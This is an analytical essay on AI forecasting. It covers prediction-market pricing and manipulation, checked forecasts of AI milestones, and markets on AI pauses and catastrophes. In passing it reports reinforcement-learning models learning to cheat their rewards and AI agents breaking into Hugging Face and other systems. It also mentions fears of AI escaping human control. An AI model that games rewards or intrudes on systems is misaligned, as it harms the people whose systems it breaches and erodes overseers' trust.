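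A good trader may be able to earn far more than 5% a year by betting on elections and football. If she can make 20%, she has no reason to trade a ten-year contract on an event with a 30% chance while its price is between 5 and 89 cents. The most skilled traders therefore have the least reason to correct long-term prices. Play money doesn't remove the problem, because a skilled Manifold trader can win more by using the same points in markets that resolve next week.

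The calculation assumes that she holds her shares to the end. If she expects other traders to adopt her view within a few months, she can buy now and sell to them. But she is then betting on other people's opinions as well as on AGI, and those traders have the same reason not to buy.

Exchanges can narrow the price range by paying interest on open positions. If an exchange pays a trader 4% when she could earn 5% elsewhere, she gives up only about 1% a year, and the range for a 30% event in ten years shrinks from 18–57 cents to about 27–37. Kalshi announced in 2024 that it would pay interest on open positions as well as on cash, at first about 4% a year, and Polymarket later introduced a similar payment on selected long-dated markets. The rates and eligible markets can change, so an analyst has to check a contract's terms before deciding how far to trust its price.

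Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so none of this applies to the 2028 and 2032 medians.

### Moving a thin market on purpose

If careful traders don't trade when the price is anywhere within a wide range, someone who wants a particular price in that range can move the market to it. Economists long thought such manipulation hardly mattered, because other traders would profit by pushing the price back. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), most of the earlier literature concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate.

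Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether bets have a lasting effect on prices in 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, bought enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points in the second, and placed no bets in the third. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again on day 60. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference between the groups came from the bets.

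Immediately after the bets, the average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups were 10 points apart. Other traders narrowed the gap to about 7.5 points in the first week, then more slowly to 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

The bets were tiny. Manifold sets prices with an automated market maker that holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares. The price of "yes" is n / (n + y), and in the basic version the market maker keeps n × y constant. If it starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50 cents, and a trader who spends about 106 points raises it to 55 cents. At the time, 100 points were worth $1 in donations to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where moving the price by 5 percentage points would have cost more than $2.

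A model in which traders dislike risk and have limited money can explain the slow recovery. When the price rises from 50 to 55 cents, people who believe the chance is 52% start buying "no", but they buy cautiously and stop well before the price is back at 50. In a simulation with 11 traders, the price moved only about 40% of the way back. Some traders also take the new price as evidence and raise their own estimates. If everyone adopted the market's estimate, the price would never come back.

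In markets with more traders than the median, other people undid 33% of the change within a week, compared with 17% in smaller markets. Markets with a matching question on Metaculus recovered by 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, though that difference was only marginally significant. An outside forecast probably helps because traders can compare the price with it.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about AGI contracts. Many of the markets concerned AI, but Rasooly and Rozzi excluded those due to resolve after 2025 because very long markets are less typical of other platforms. They acknowledged that these long markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. They also bet only once in each market, whereas a determined manipulator could keep buying. Play money probably matters less than it might seem, since they also moved prices in a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency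 redeemable for dollars, by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The effect faded, perhaps faster than in the main experiment, but was still visible at the end of the six days for which they had full data.

Prices on large exchanges cost more to move, but well-funded traders can still move them. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites the French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily raised his odds. It also reports research in which well-funded traders held prices away from what the evidence supported for meaningful periods. Trump won, so the French trader may simply have been confident that he would. For this kind of reason, *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) does not infer anyone's intent from a price movement. It treats the cost of moving a price as the main difference between markets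 and other signals people might try to fake, such as opinion on social media.

For a contract on AGI, that cost could be low. Suppose a yes-or-no market runs on Hanson's formula with b set to 10,000, and the true chance of AGI within ten years is 30%. Someone who wants a more striking headline can push the price from 30 to 50 cents by buying $3,365 of shares. Those shares will pay $2,542 on average, so she can expect to lose about $823, plus the interest she gives up. The price is still inside the 18–57 range, so a trader who puts the chance at 30% and plans to hold to the end will not bet against her.

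Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may want to distort prices in this way to influence public expectations, and that thin, long-dated markets are the most exposed. They give no example of anyone doing it. A company raising money or a campaigner for strict regulation might want the market to show an early date, while a company hoping to avoid new rules might prefer a late one. Even without manipulation, Manifold's traders differ from the general public. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an informal survey in which most users said they were aligned with or interested in the rationalist movement, an online community that has discussed the dangers of AI for years.

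Somebody could also manipulate a market's result instead of its price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* found traders doing this in very short contracts on cryptocurrency prices, by trading the currency itself just before the deadline. In AGI markets, the people with that power work at the laboratories, since a company can decide when to make an announcement and which definition to use.

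### What the forecasts are still good for

Even with these faults, the platforms leave a public record with fixed wording and a date on every forecast. Many prominent predictions about AGI lack both. Lee examines the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich scores his predictions every year, but Lee doubts that anyone can score that one. Outsiders can identify flaws in the Metaculus questions, such as the Atari game, because the criteria are written down.

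Sarma and colleagues note that platforms also react to new information faster than annual surveys, often within a short time of a major model release. An analyst can compare the median forecast on the day before a release with the median a week later. Because the question's wording and most of the crowd stay the same, the change shows roughly how much the release surprised people who follow AI closely, even if both forecasts are wrong.

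Changes in a forecast are a better guide to new information on Metaculus than in a long-dated market. If news about a new model raises a trader's probability of AGI within ten years from 30% to 40%, the range of prices at which she won't trade moves from 18–57 cents to 25–63 cents. A contract at 35 cents is inside both ranges, so she does not trade and the price need not move. A week with little price movement in the market may mean that nobody learned anything or that nobody found it worthwhile to bet.

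Forecasts that react quickly can still be wrong. Metaculus has good calibration on short, well-specified questions, but no forecaster has a track record on AGI. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), points out that people learn to forecast by checking their results, which they can rarely do when questions take years to resolve. Habits that help with short questions, such as expecting little change, may make forecasts worse on long ones. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will usually take decades to happen, and until then forecasters who say 0% will look more accurate than those who say 2%.

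Sempere still thinks forecasting compares reasonably well with other ways of anticipating AI, such as books, theoretical arguments and deference to prominent thinkers. His colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five working definitions of human-level AGI, so Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into one index. For the translation agency, that index might include the price of machine-translating a contract, the error rate on legal documents and the share of its customers who have stopped using human translators. Questions about these would resolve within a year or two, so the agency would soon find out whether its forecasters were any good.

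## Forecasts of AI milestones checked against results

Few forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because nobody can measure calibration without them. Most settled forecasts come from surveys and tournaments, whose participants state probabilities but do not trade, and market prices with a known outcome are even rarer.

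### The 2022 tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting contests, or specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines them.

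In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Three other settled questions asked about scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH contains competition problems, QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts, and MMLU is the exam set also used in Metaculus's harder AGI question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to these outcomes.

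| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives a Brier score of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and about 0.58 for the experts. Both are much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

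The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may be because they expected all technology to advance faster. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

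Individual participants did no better than simple algorithms that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains the algorithms' success by noting that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the four AI questions, predicting no change would have failed badly.

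These results come from one set of superforecasters. Sempere reports that his own forecasting group, Samotsvety, was more inclined to expect large changes from AI than the tournament's recruits were, so other skilled forecasters might have missed by less. Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term dangers to humanity, so the tournament has not yet shown whose estimates of those dangers deserve more trust.

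### Coding problems and a small benchmark

In 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters.

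In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score that any AI model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

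The experts' error was probably smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out beneath the article that the subset had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one, so the experts were predicting a rise to about two. GPT-5.2 later solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also concerned the best score by any model, and with many models taking the test, one of them is more likely to get lucky. Good forecasters should have allowed for that, but the result is weaker evidence about the speed of AI progress than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

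Benchmark scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. Sarma and colleagues report that developers have trained models on data containing questions from widely used tests, and that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Forecasters who correctly expected slow progress in reasoning could therefore still underestimate the score.

### The length of task that AI can finish

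METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that these systems can complete, in the hours a human expert would need. Its 80% time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

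METR published a new result on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. That passed the public's forecast for December and came close to the other two forecasts with more than seven months left. The experts' forecast could still prove right, but only if the record barely moved for the rest of the year.

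The panel's longer forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply. To rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December, the horizon has to double about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. Yet the median expert gave an eight-hour horizon only a 50% chance by 2030, while the superforecasters' median date was 2028 and the public's was 2037. A slowdown is possible, but planners who use these dates should ask why the forecasters expected one.

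### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven mathematical problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved when a panel of experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

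The top quarter of experts put the probability by 2040 at 81% or higher, and the bottom quarter put it at 30% or lower (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Ren and Khoja (2025) were more confident in December 2025. Their *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* gave a 70% probability that at least four of the seven problems would be solved by 2040, by anyone. The Poincaré conjecture, which is already solved, counts towards the four, so the forecast required three more solutions.

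On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's Claude model.

### How far anyone has verified the two proofs

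Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A machine-checked proof can still mislead if the checking program has a bug or if the formal statement differs from the original problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established theorems, ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result. The volunteers also used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis already in Mathlib, and they certified the proof on 21 November.

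Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also checked the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 of its modules compiled and that its five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The evidence that the theorem is true is therefore very strong, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). thezvi, a blogger who follows AI, reports that Anthropic has since cut the proof from about 17 million lines of code to 76,000.

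OpenAI also published a written proof and a Lean version in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company says that a smooth fluid, pushed by a smooth external force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This would prove statements C and D in Clay's formulation of the problem. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, but that independent mathematicians still had to examine it.

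The Navier-Stokes result met with more doubt than the Riemann one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but called the result "not without controversy". Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reported that OpenAI was in a dispute with mathematicians who had published their own Lean proofs. In December the Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) relayed a BBC report that some critics thought OpenAI had relied on earlier work more than it acknowledged, and that researchers had less confidence in its proof than in Alpöge's.

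Clay has accepted neither solution. Its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, a solution must have appeared in a qualifying publication at least two years earlier and be generally accepted by mathematicians. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, has said the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive a prize whose rules were written before AI could do such work.

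### Which forecasts the proofs settle

The expert panel's question covers AI that "substantially assists", and Claude's help meets that criterion. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then made advances that relied on some mathematics beyond his command. The median expert had given this a 10% chance of happening by 2027, and it had happened by November 2026. But if the panel's organisers wait for Clay's acceptance, the question cannot resolve yes before late 2028. The 10% forecast for 2027 would then receive a good Brier score, even though the forecasters had misjudged how soon AI could help with such a proof.

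Other platforms used stricter wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030. The Riemann proof would probably not count, because Alpöge guided the work. The Navier–Stokes proof is more likely to count, though it would still need to be published in a journal. *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, reports that mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts.

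The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% in November 2025, with 230 forecasters. The answer may depend on which proof mathematicians accept first and on how much human help the question allows.

### What the markets did

In July 2025, traders in Manifold's play-money market *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put the chance of an AI solution between 2025 and 2029 at 31%. The panel's median expert, surveyed that year, gave a 20% chance by 2030. The market's question was probably harder to satisfy, since it required the AI to produce a formally accepted proof, while the panel's question also counted substantial help from AI. The traders' forecast therefore looks somewhat better than the median expert's, but worse than those of the top quarter of experts, who gave at least 50% by 2030.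 This evidence doesn't justify ranking markets above experts, because it comes from a single event that may not yet count under the market's rules.

Metaculus's median forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the proof was announced, according to thezvi's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so the crowd's opinion just before the announcement was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. The forecasters also could not know that Alpöge had already found the proof on 15 November and was waiting for permission to announce it.

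Matt Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt on the result. In December 2024, Schwartz had bet at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. At those odds, his side was worth taking only for someone who put the chance above 50%, so Litt's bet was probably sensible even though he lost. In July 2026, someone else wrote a story in which the hypothesis was settled on 21 November, the day of the Lean certification. The same story had AI overturning the halting problem and Gödel's theorem the following February. Sempere quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who now helps to run the expert panel, as saying that "odd lucky hits" are inevitable when many people make many forecasts.

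After the Riemann proof, the price on a real-money market for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. thezvi thought that 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction, and that the 16% price on a verified solution within 37 days was too high. A trader who bought at 5 cents and sold at 50 made ten times her money without anyone solving the problem, so her profit is not evidence that either price was accurate.

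### Whether the errors ran one way

Nearly all the forecasts that missed on AI capabilities were too slow. AI reached Olympiad gold, the benchmark scores and the Riemann proof sooner than the median forecaster expected, and within weeks it came close to the task length forecast for the end of the year. But part of this pattern comes from the order in which questions settle. A question about whether AI will solve a problem by 2040 can resolve yes in any year until then, but it cannot resolve no until 2040. The same is true of record scores, which can pass a forecast early but cannot fall short of it until the deadline. So in 2026 an analyst who counts only settled questions will find many forecasts that were too slow and few that were too fast.

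Questions that settle on a fixed date whatever happens give the fairest evidence. The three benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament came closest to this, and both groups underestimated progress on all three. That supports the view that forecasters were too cautious about AI, at least on the kinds of tests that language models were about to master.

Some forecasts have been too early, or may prove to be. Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" has moved later, perhaps because of the question's Atari criterion. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the leaders of the main AI companies predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and those dates have barely begun to arrive. Planners who respond to recent forecasts that were too late by moving every AI date earlier may therefore overcorrect, especially when an event depends on publication, regulation or customers as well as model capability.

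### Why a handful of linked questions is weak evidence

Suppose that the four outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent of one another. The superforecasters' probability that all four would happen would then have been

0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. A miss that unlikely would be close to proof that their forecasts were too low.

But better language models contributed to all four results. If the outcomes were completely linked, the chance of all four implied by the superforecasters' forecasts could be as high as their smallest probability, 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the results would be about 2,000 times as likely under the forecasts of a rival who gave every outcome 50%, but if they were completely linked, only about 22 times as likely. A ratio of 22 is still evidence against the superforecasters, but it amounts to one surprise, which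 even a well-calibrated forecaster will occasionally have.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent questions. If n questions have an average correlation of ρ between their outcomes, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, four questions are worth about 1.2 independent questions, and a hundred are still worth about 1.2. The panel's three Millennium forecasts, for 2027, 2030 and 2040, are an extreme case, because a single proof could settle all of them. Counting them as three errors would exaggerate how badly the experts did.

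More coding and mathematics benchmarks would therefore add little evidence about forecasters' calibration. Questions whose outcomes depend partly on other causes would add more, and the expert panel has asked some. Its median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That growth depends on power supplies and investment as well as on AI. The median expert also expects people with up to one year of experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies. If AI progresses quickly but the data centres run late and junior hiring recovers, an analyst will be able to tell whether the panel misjudged AI's effects or only its speed.

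## Markets on AI pauses and AI catastrophes

On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted on X that its traders saw a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. Anthropic is one of the world's largest buyers of computing capacity, so a pause would matter to chip makers, investors and people who worry about AI safety. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) called the figure "far too high for investors with exposure to AI infrastructure to ignore". Neither the post nor the article gave the contract's rules or trading volume, so readers could not tell what would count as a pause or how much trading had produced the price.

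### What counts as a pause

Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had halted part of its training, which counts as a pause by some definitions. Anthropic and OpenAI had both partly blamed recent security incidents on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and sometimes learns to cheat instead. Whether a partial halt would settle a pause contract depends on the contract's wording, which varies widely.

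| Market | What counts | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons before 2027 | 10% on 3 June 2026, 13% on 8 June |
| Manifold, copying a Metaculus question | OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause of all training runs above a certain size, citing safety, before 2026 | 12%, later 4% |
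| Manifold, a user's own question | A very large technology company announces a pause or meaningful limit on AI development, mainly for safety, before 2027 | 25% in May 2026 |

Kalshi's terms are so broad that Anthropic's partial halt would seem to satisfy them. Even a short interruption might, such as when OpenAI's monitoring system automatically pauses a model because staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. But the rules, as reproduced in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, name the New York Times as the source that verifies the outcome. Longterm Wiki therefore describes the contract as, in effect, a bet on whether the newspaper will publish a certain type of article.

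ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* drew little trading, with $4 in a day in early June and about $5,000 since the contract opened. Longterm Wiki gives a total of about $27,000. The two totals would agree if the larger one counts every share as $1 and traders paid an average of about 18 cents per share.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* is narrower and would not count a halt to one kind of training. The third question, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, counts delayed product releases, but only from companies with a market value above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, but its sales in late July 2026 were running at $65 billion a year, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape*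 (2026). Whether Anthropic qualifies could depend on which figure the question's author accepts.

Exchanges can also clarify the rules after an event. Traders bet almost $3 million on a Polymarket contract about when Anthropic would release Claude Mythos. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable, a related but more limited model, Polymarket added that any model the company officially described as "Mythos-class" would count. Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos* reported that this infuriated traders who had bet on other dates. Traders could be just as angry in a dispute over whether a halt, a delay or a reassignment of staff counts as a "pause".

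### The delay that Anthropic announced

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of data before developers refine its behaviour. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, and was not a response to any incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work.

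StanislavKrym's headline calls this a pause, while Rojas and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) call it a delay. It began in November, so "yes" shares in the October contract could pay out only if some smaller halt counted. The traders may have been right to expect this kind of event, but a few weeks too early.

Polymarket's October price was far above what the Kalshi price had implied in June. If a pause was equally likely on every remaining day, Kalshi's 13% over 207 days is about a 1.4% chance in any three weeks, for four companies together. Polymarket's traders gave 40% over three weeks for one company. The markets' different wording may explain part of the gap, but the news had also changed. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models.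 In the summer, Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* argued that a slowdown was more likely than not. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown.

However, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted that Anthropic released a new Claude model on 7 October and that the industry's product launches "did not look like a pause". This was weak evidence against a pause, because a company can release a model it has finished training while holding back the next one.

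### What outsiders could do with the 40%

24/7 Wall St. argued that a pause of any length would hurt suppliers of chips, hardware and power first. This argument is weaker for suppliers with long contracts. Anthropic has committed $518 billion to computing capacity over the next decade, or about $1 billion a week, and according to AI Central, Anthropic owes most of this whether or not it uses the capacity. A supplier with that kind of contract would lose little from a six-week pause. A company paid by the job to install cooling equipment would be more exposed, but it would need to know how long the pause might last, and the Metaculus question counts a two-day halt the same as a two-year halt.

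An investor could compare the 40% chance of a pause with the chance of a crash. On the same day, 24/7 Wall St. reported that Polymarket's traders gave a 6% chance of the "AI bubble" bursting by the end of the year. Even if every crash followed a pause, the chance of a crash given a pause could be no more than 0.06 / 0.40, or 15%. If both prices were roughly right, most traders did not expect a pause to ruin AI companies. This calculation is probably more useful to an investor than the 40% alone, although it depends on how the exchange defined both events.

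For a regulator, the reason for a pause matters more than its probability. A regulator who took a 40% price as a sign that Anthropic was hiding an accident might have spent weeks investigating an accident that, by Amodei's account, had not happened. Regulators also have better ways to find out, such as the subpoena that California's attorney general served in an investigation of cybersecurity incidents. More generally, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that an official might plan only slightly differently for a 40% chance of an event than for a 20% chance, even when the price is accurate.

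### When the people who decide can read the price

A few people decide whether Anthropic pauses. Its seven co-founders have asked shareholders to give them 50.1% of the votes. Kalshi bars the labs' employees from its pause contract, and Polymarket has barred people with "authority or influence" over an outcome from trading on it since March 2026, according to CBS News' *Polymarket buckles down on insider trading after scrutiny over suspiciously timed bets*. These rules address insider trading, but executives can still let the price affect their decision.

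Suppose Anthropic's leaders would have a 20% chance of pausing if no market existed. Each extra cent on the price makes a pause half a percentage point more likely, because investors who expect a pause will punish the company less for it. A price c that correctly forecasts the decision must satisfy

c = 0.2 + 0.5c,

which gives 40 cents. Now suppose the chance without a market is 60%, and each extra cent makes a pause half a point less likely, because the executives don't want to seem to be following gamblers. Then c = 0.6 − 0.5c, which also gives 40 cents. The same accurate price is consistent with a company that was unlikely to pause and with one that probably would have.

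This influence gives campaigners and shareholders a motive to move the price, which would be cheap in a market as thin as Kalshi's.

### Prices for events that make money more valuable

A shareholder in a chip maker might reasonably pay more for a pause contract than its expected payout. If Anthropic pauses, her shares may fall, and the contract's $1 payout would arrive when she needs the money more. She might pay 45 cents to insure against an event she thinks is 40% likely. The 5-cent difference is a risk premium.

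Suppose an extra dollar is worth m₁ to her if the event happens and m₀ if it does not. A "yes" share at price c gains her 1 − c with probability p and loses her c with probability 1 − p. She is indifferent between buying and not buying when p × m₁ × (1 − c) = (1 − p) × m₀ × c, which gives

price = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

If an AI disaster has a 5% probability and would make money worth three times as much, a contract that pays $1 if it happens would be priced at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.95), or about 14 cents. An analyst who read that price as a 14% chance would overestimate the risk almost threefold.

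She can recover the probability from the price c if she knows k = m₁ / m₀, the factor by which the event would change the value of money. The probability is c / (c + k(1 − c)), so a 10-cent price could correspond to any of the following probabilities, depending on k.

| Value of money if the event happens, compared with otherwise | Probability behind a 10-cent price |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 18% |
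| The same | 10% |
| Twice as much | 5.3% |
| Three times as much | 3.6% |

The top row fits an AI boom that makes traders rich, so prices may understate the chance of very good outcomes. The other rows fit increasingly severe disasters. Under the standard model in which traders maximise expected log wealth, k is 3 if the event destroys two-thirds of a trader's wealth. Most AI accidents would destroy far less. If a faulty medical system killed 200 people, few traders would be noticeably poorer, and k would be close to 1. Traders whom a disaster would not harm can also sell "yes" shares to those who fear it, which pushes the price back towards the probability.

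Insurance works the same way. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* proposes catastrophe insurance at, for example, 5 cents per dollar of cover, so that emergency-response organisations would have money in a catastrophe. If a dollar would be worth three times as much to them during a catastrophe, they should buy whenever they think the chance of one is above about 1.7%.

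### Why the price of extinction is zero

Money is worth nothing if everybody dies, so m₁ is zero and the formula gives a price of zero whether the probability of extinction is 0.01% or 50%.

In a market on human extinction, only people who bet against it can collect. A "no" share pays $1 if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, the buyer would have lost her money anyway. A "yes" buyer loses his stake if humanity survives and can't collect if it doesn't, because he would be dead. A reader commenting on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community* recalls people describing bets against extinction as free internet points, and asks why anyone would put real money on a position they could never win. A "yes" buyer could hope to sell his shares at a higher price during a scare, but the next buyer couldn't collect either.

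Markets on extinction may still show a price above zero, but that price means little. Suppose a contract on extinction by 2036 trades at 3 cents. Traders who think the price is too high would have to tie up money for years for a tiny return, so a few people buying "yes" as a joke or a protest could keep it at 3 cents.

### What markets on smaller disasters can show

Traders can collect their winnings after a disaster if the exchange and the dollar survive it. A contract might pay $1 if, before 2030, a single AI accident kills at least 100 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The bill the Senate has approved might prohibit contracts based on deaths, so an exchange might have to base them on damage instead.

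A series of such contracts would show how quickly the risk falls as the death toll rises. Suppose traders put the chance of an accident killing at least 10 people at 20%, at least 100 at 8% and at least 1,000 at 3.2%. Each tenfold increase in the toll multiplies the probability by 0.4. Extending that pattern to eight billion deaths gives a probability of about 1 in 17,000. But the people most worried about extinction usually fear an AI system that escapes human control, which would not be a scaled-up version of an industrial accident. The prices would therefore be a poor guide to extinction risk, though an analyst could use them to plan hospital capacity or insurance.

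Prices of contracts on very large disasters also leave out the worst cases. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, and a 4% chance that it kills everyone. Traders ignore outcomes in which they die, so a contract on at least a tenth of humanity dying is priced at about 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.95), or 1 cent, although the true chance is 5%. The same reader made this objection to forecasts of a 10% fall in population.

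Even for a moderate disaster, a useful warning can undermine the contract. Suppose the chance of a major AI accident is 20% if a regulator does nothing and 2% if it restricts the system, and the regulator has promised to act whenever the price exceeds 10 cents. At a price of 20 cents, the regulator would act and a "yes" share would be worth 2 cents, while at a price of 2 cents it would do nothing and the share would be worth 20 cents. The only stable price is 10 cents, with traders unsure whether the regulator will act. People who buy "yes" lose money whenever their warning works, so they have less reason to give it.

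### Bets paid in advance

In a bet on human extinction, the person who expects extinction can be paid first, which gives him time to spend the money. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

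The terms are those of a loan that the borrower repays only if humanity survives. Caplan earns about 5.5% a year after inflation if he is right and Yudkowsky pays. Yudkowsky gains on average if

p > 1 − 100 × (1 + r)¹³ / 200,

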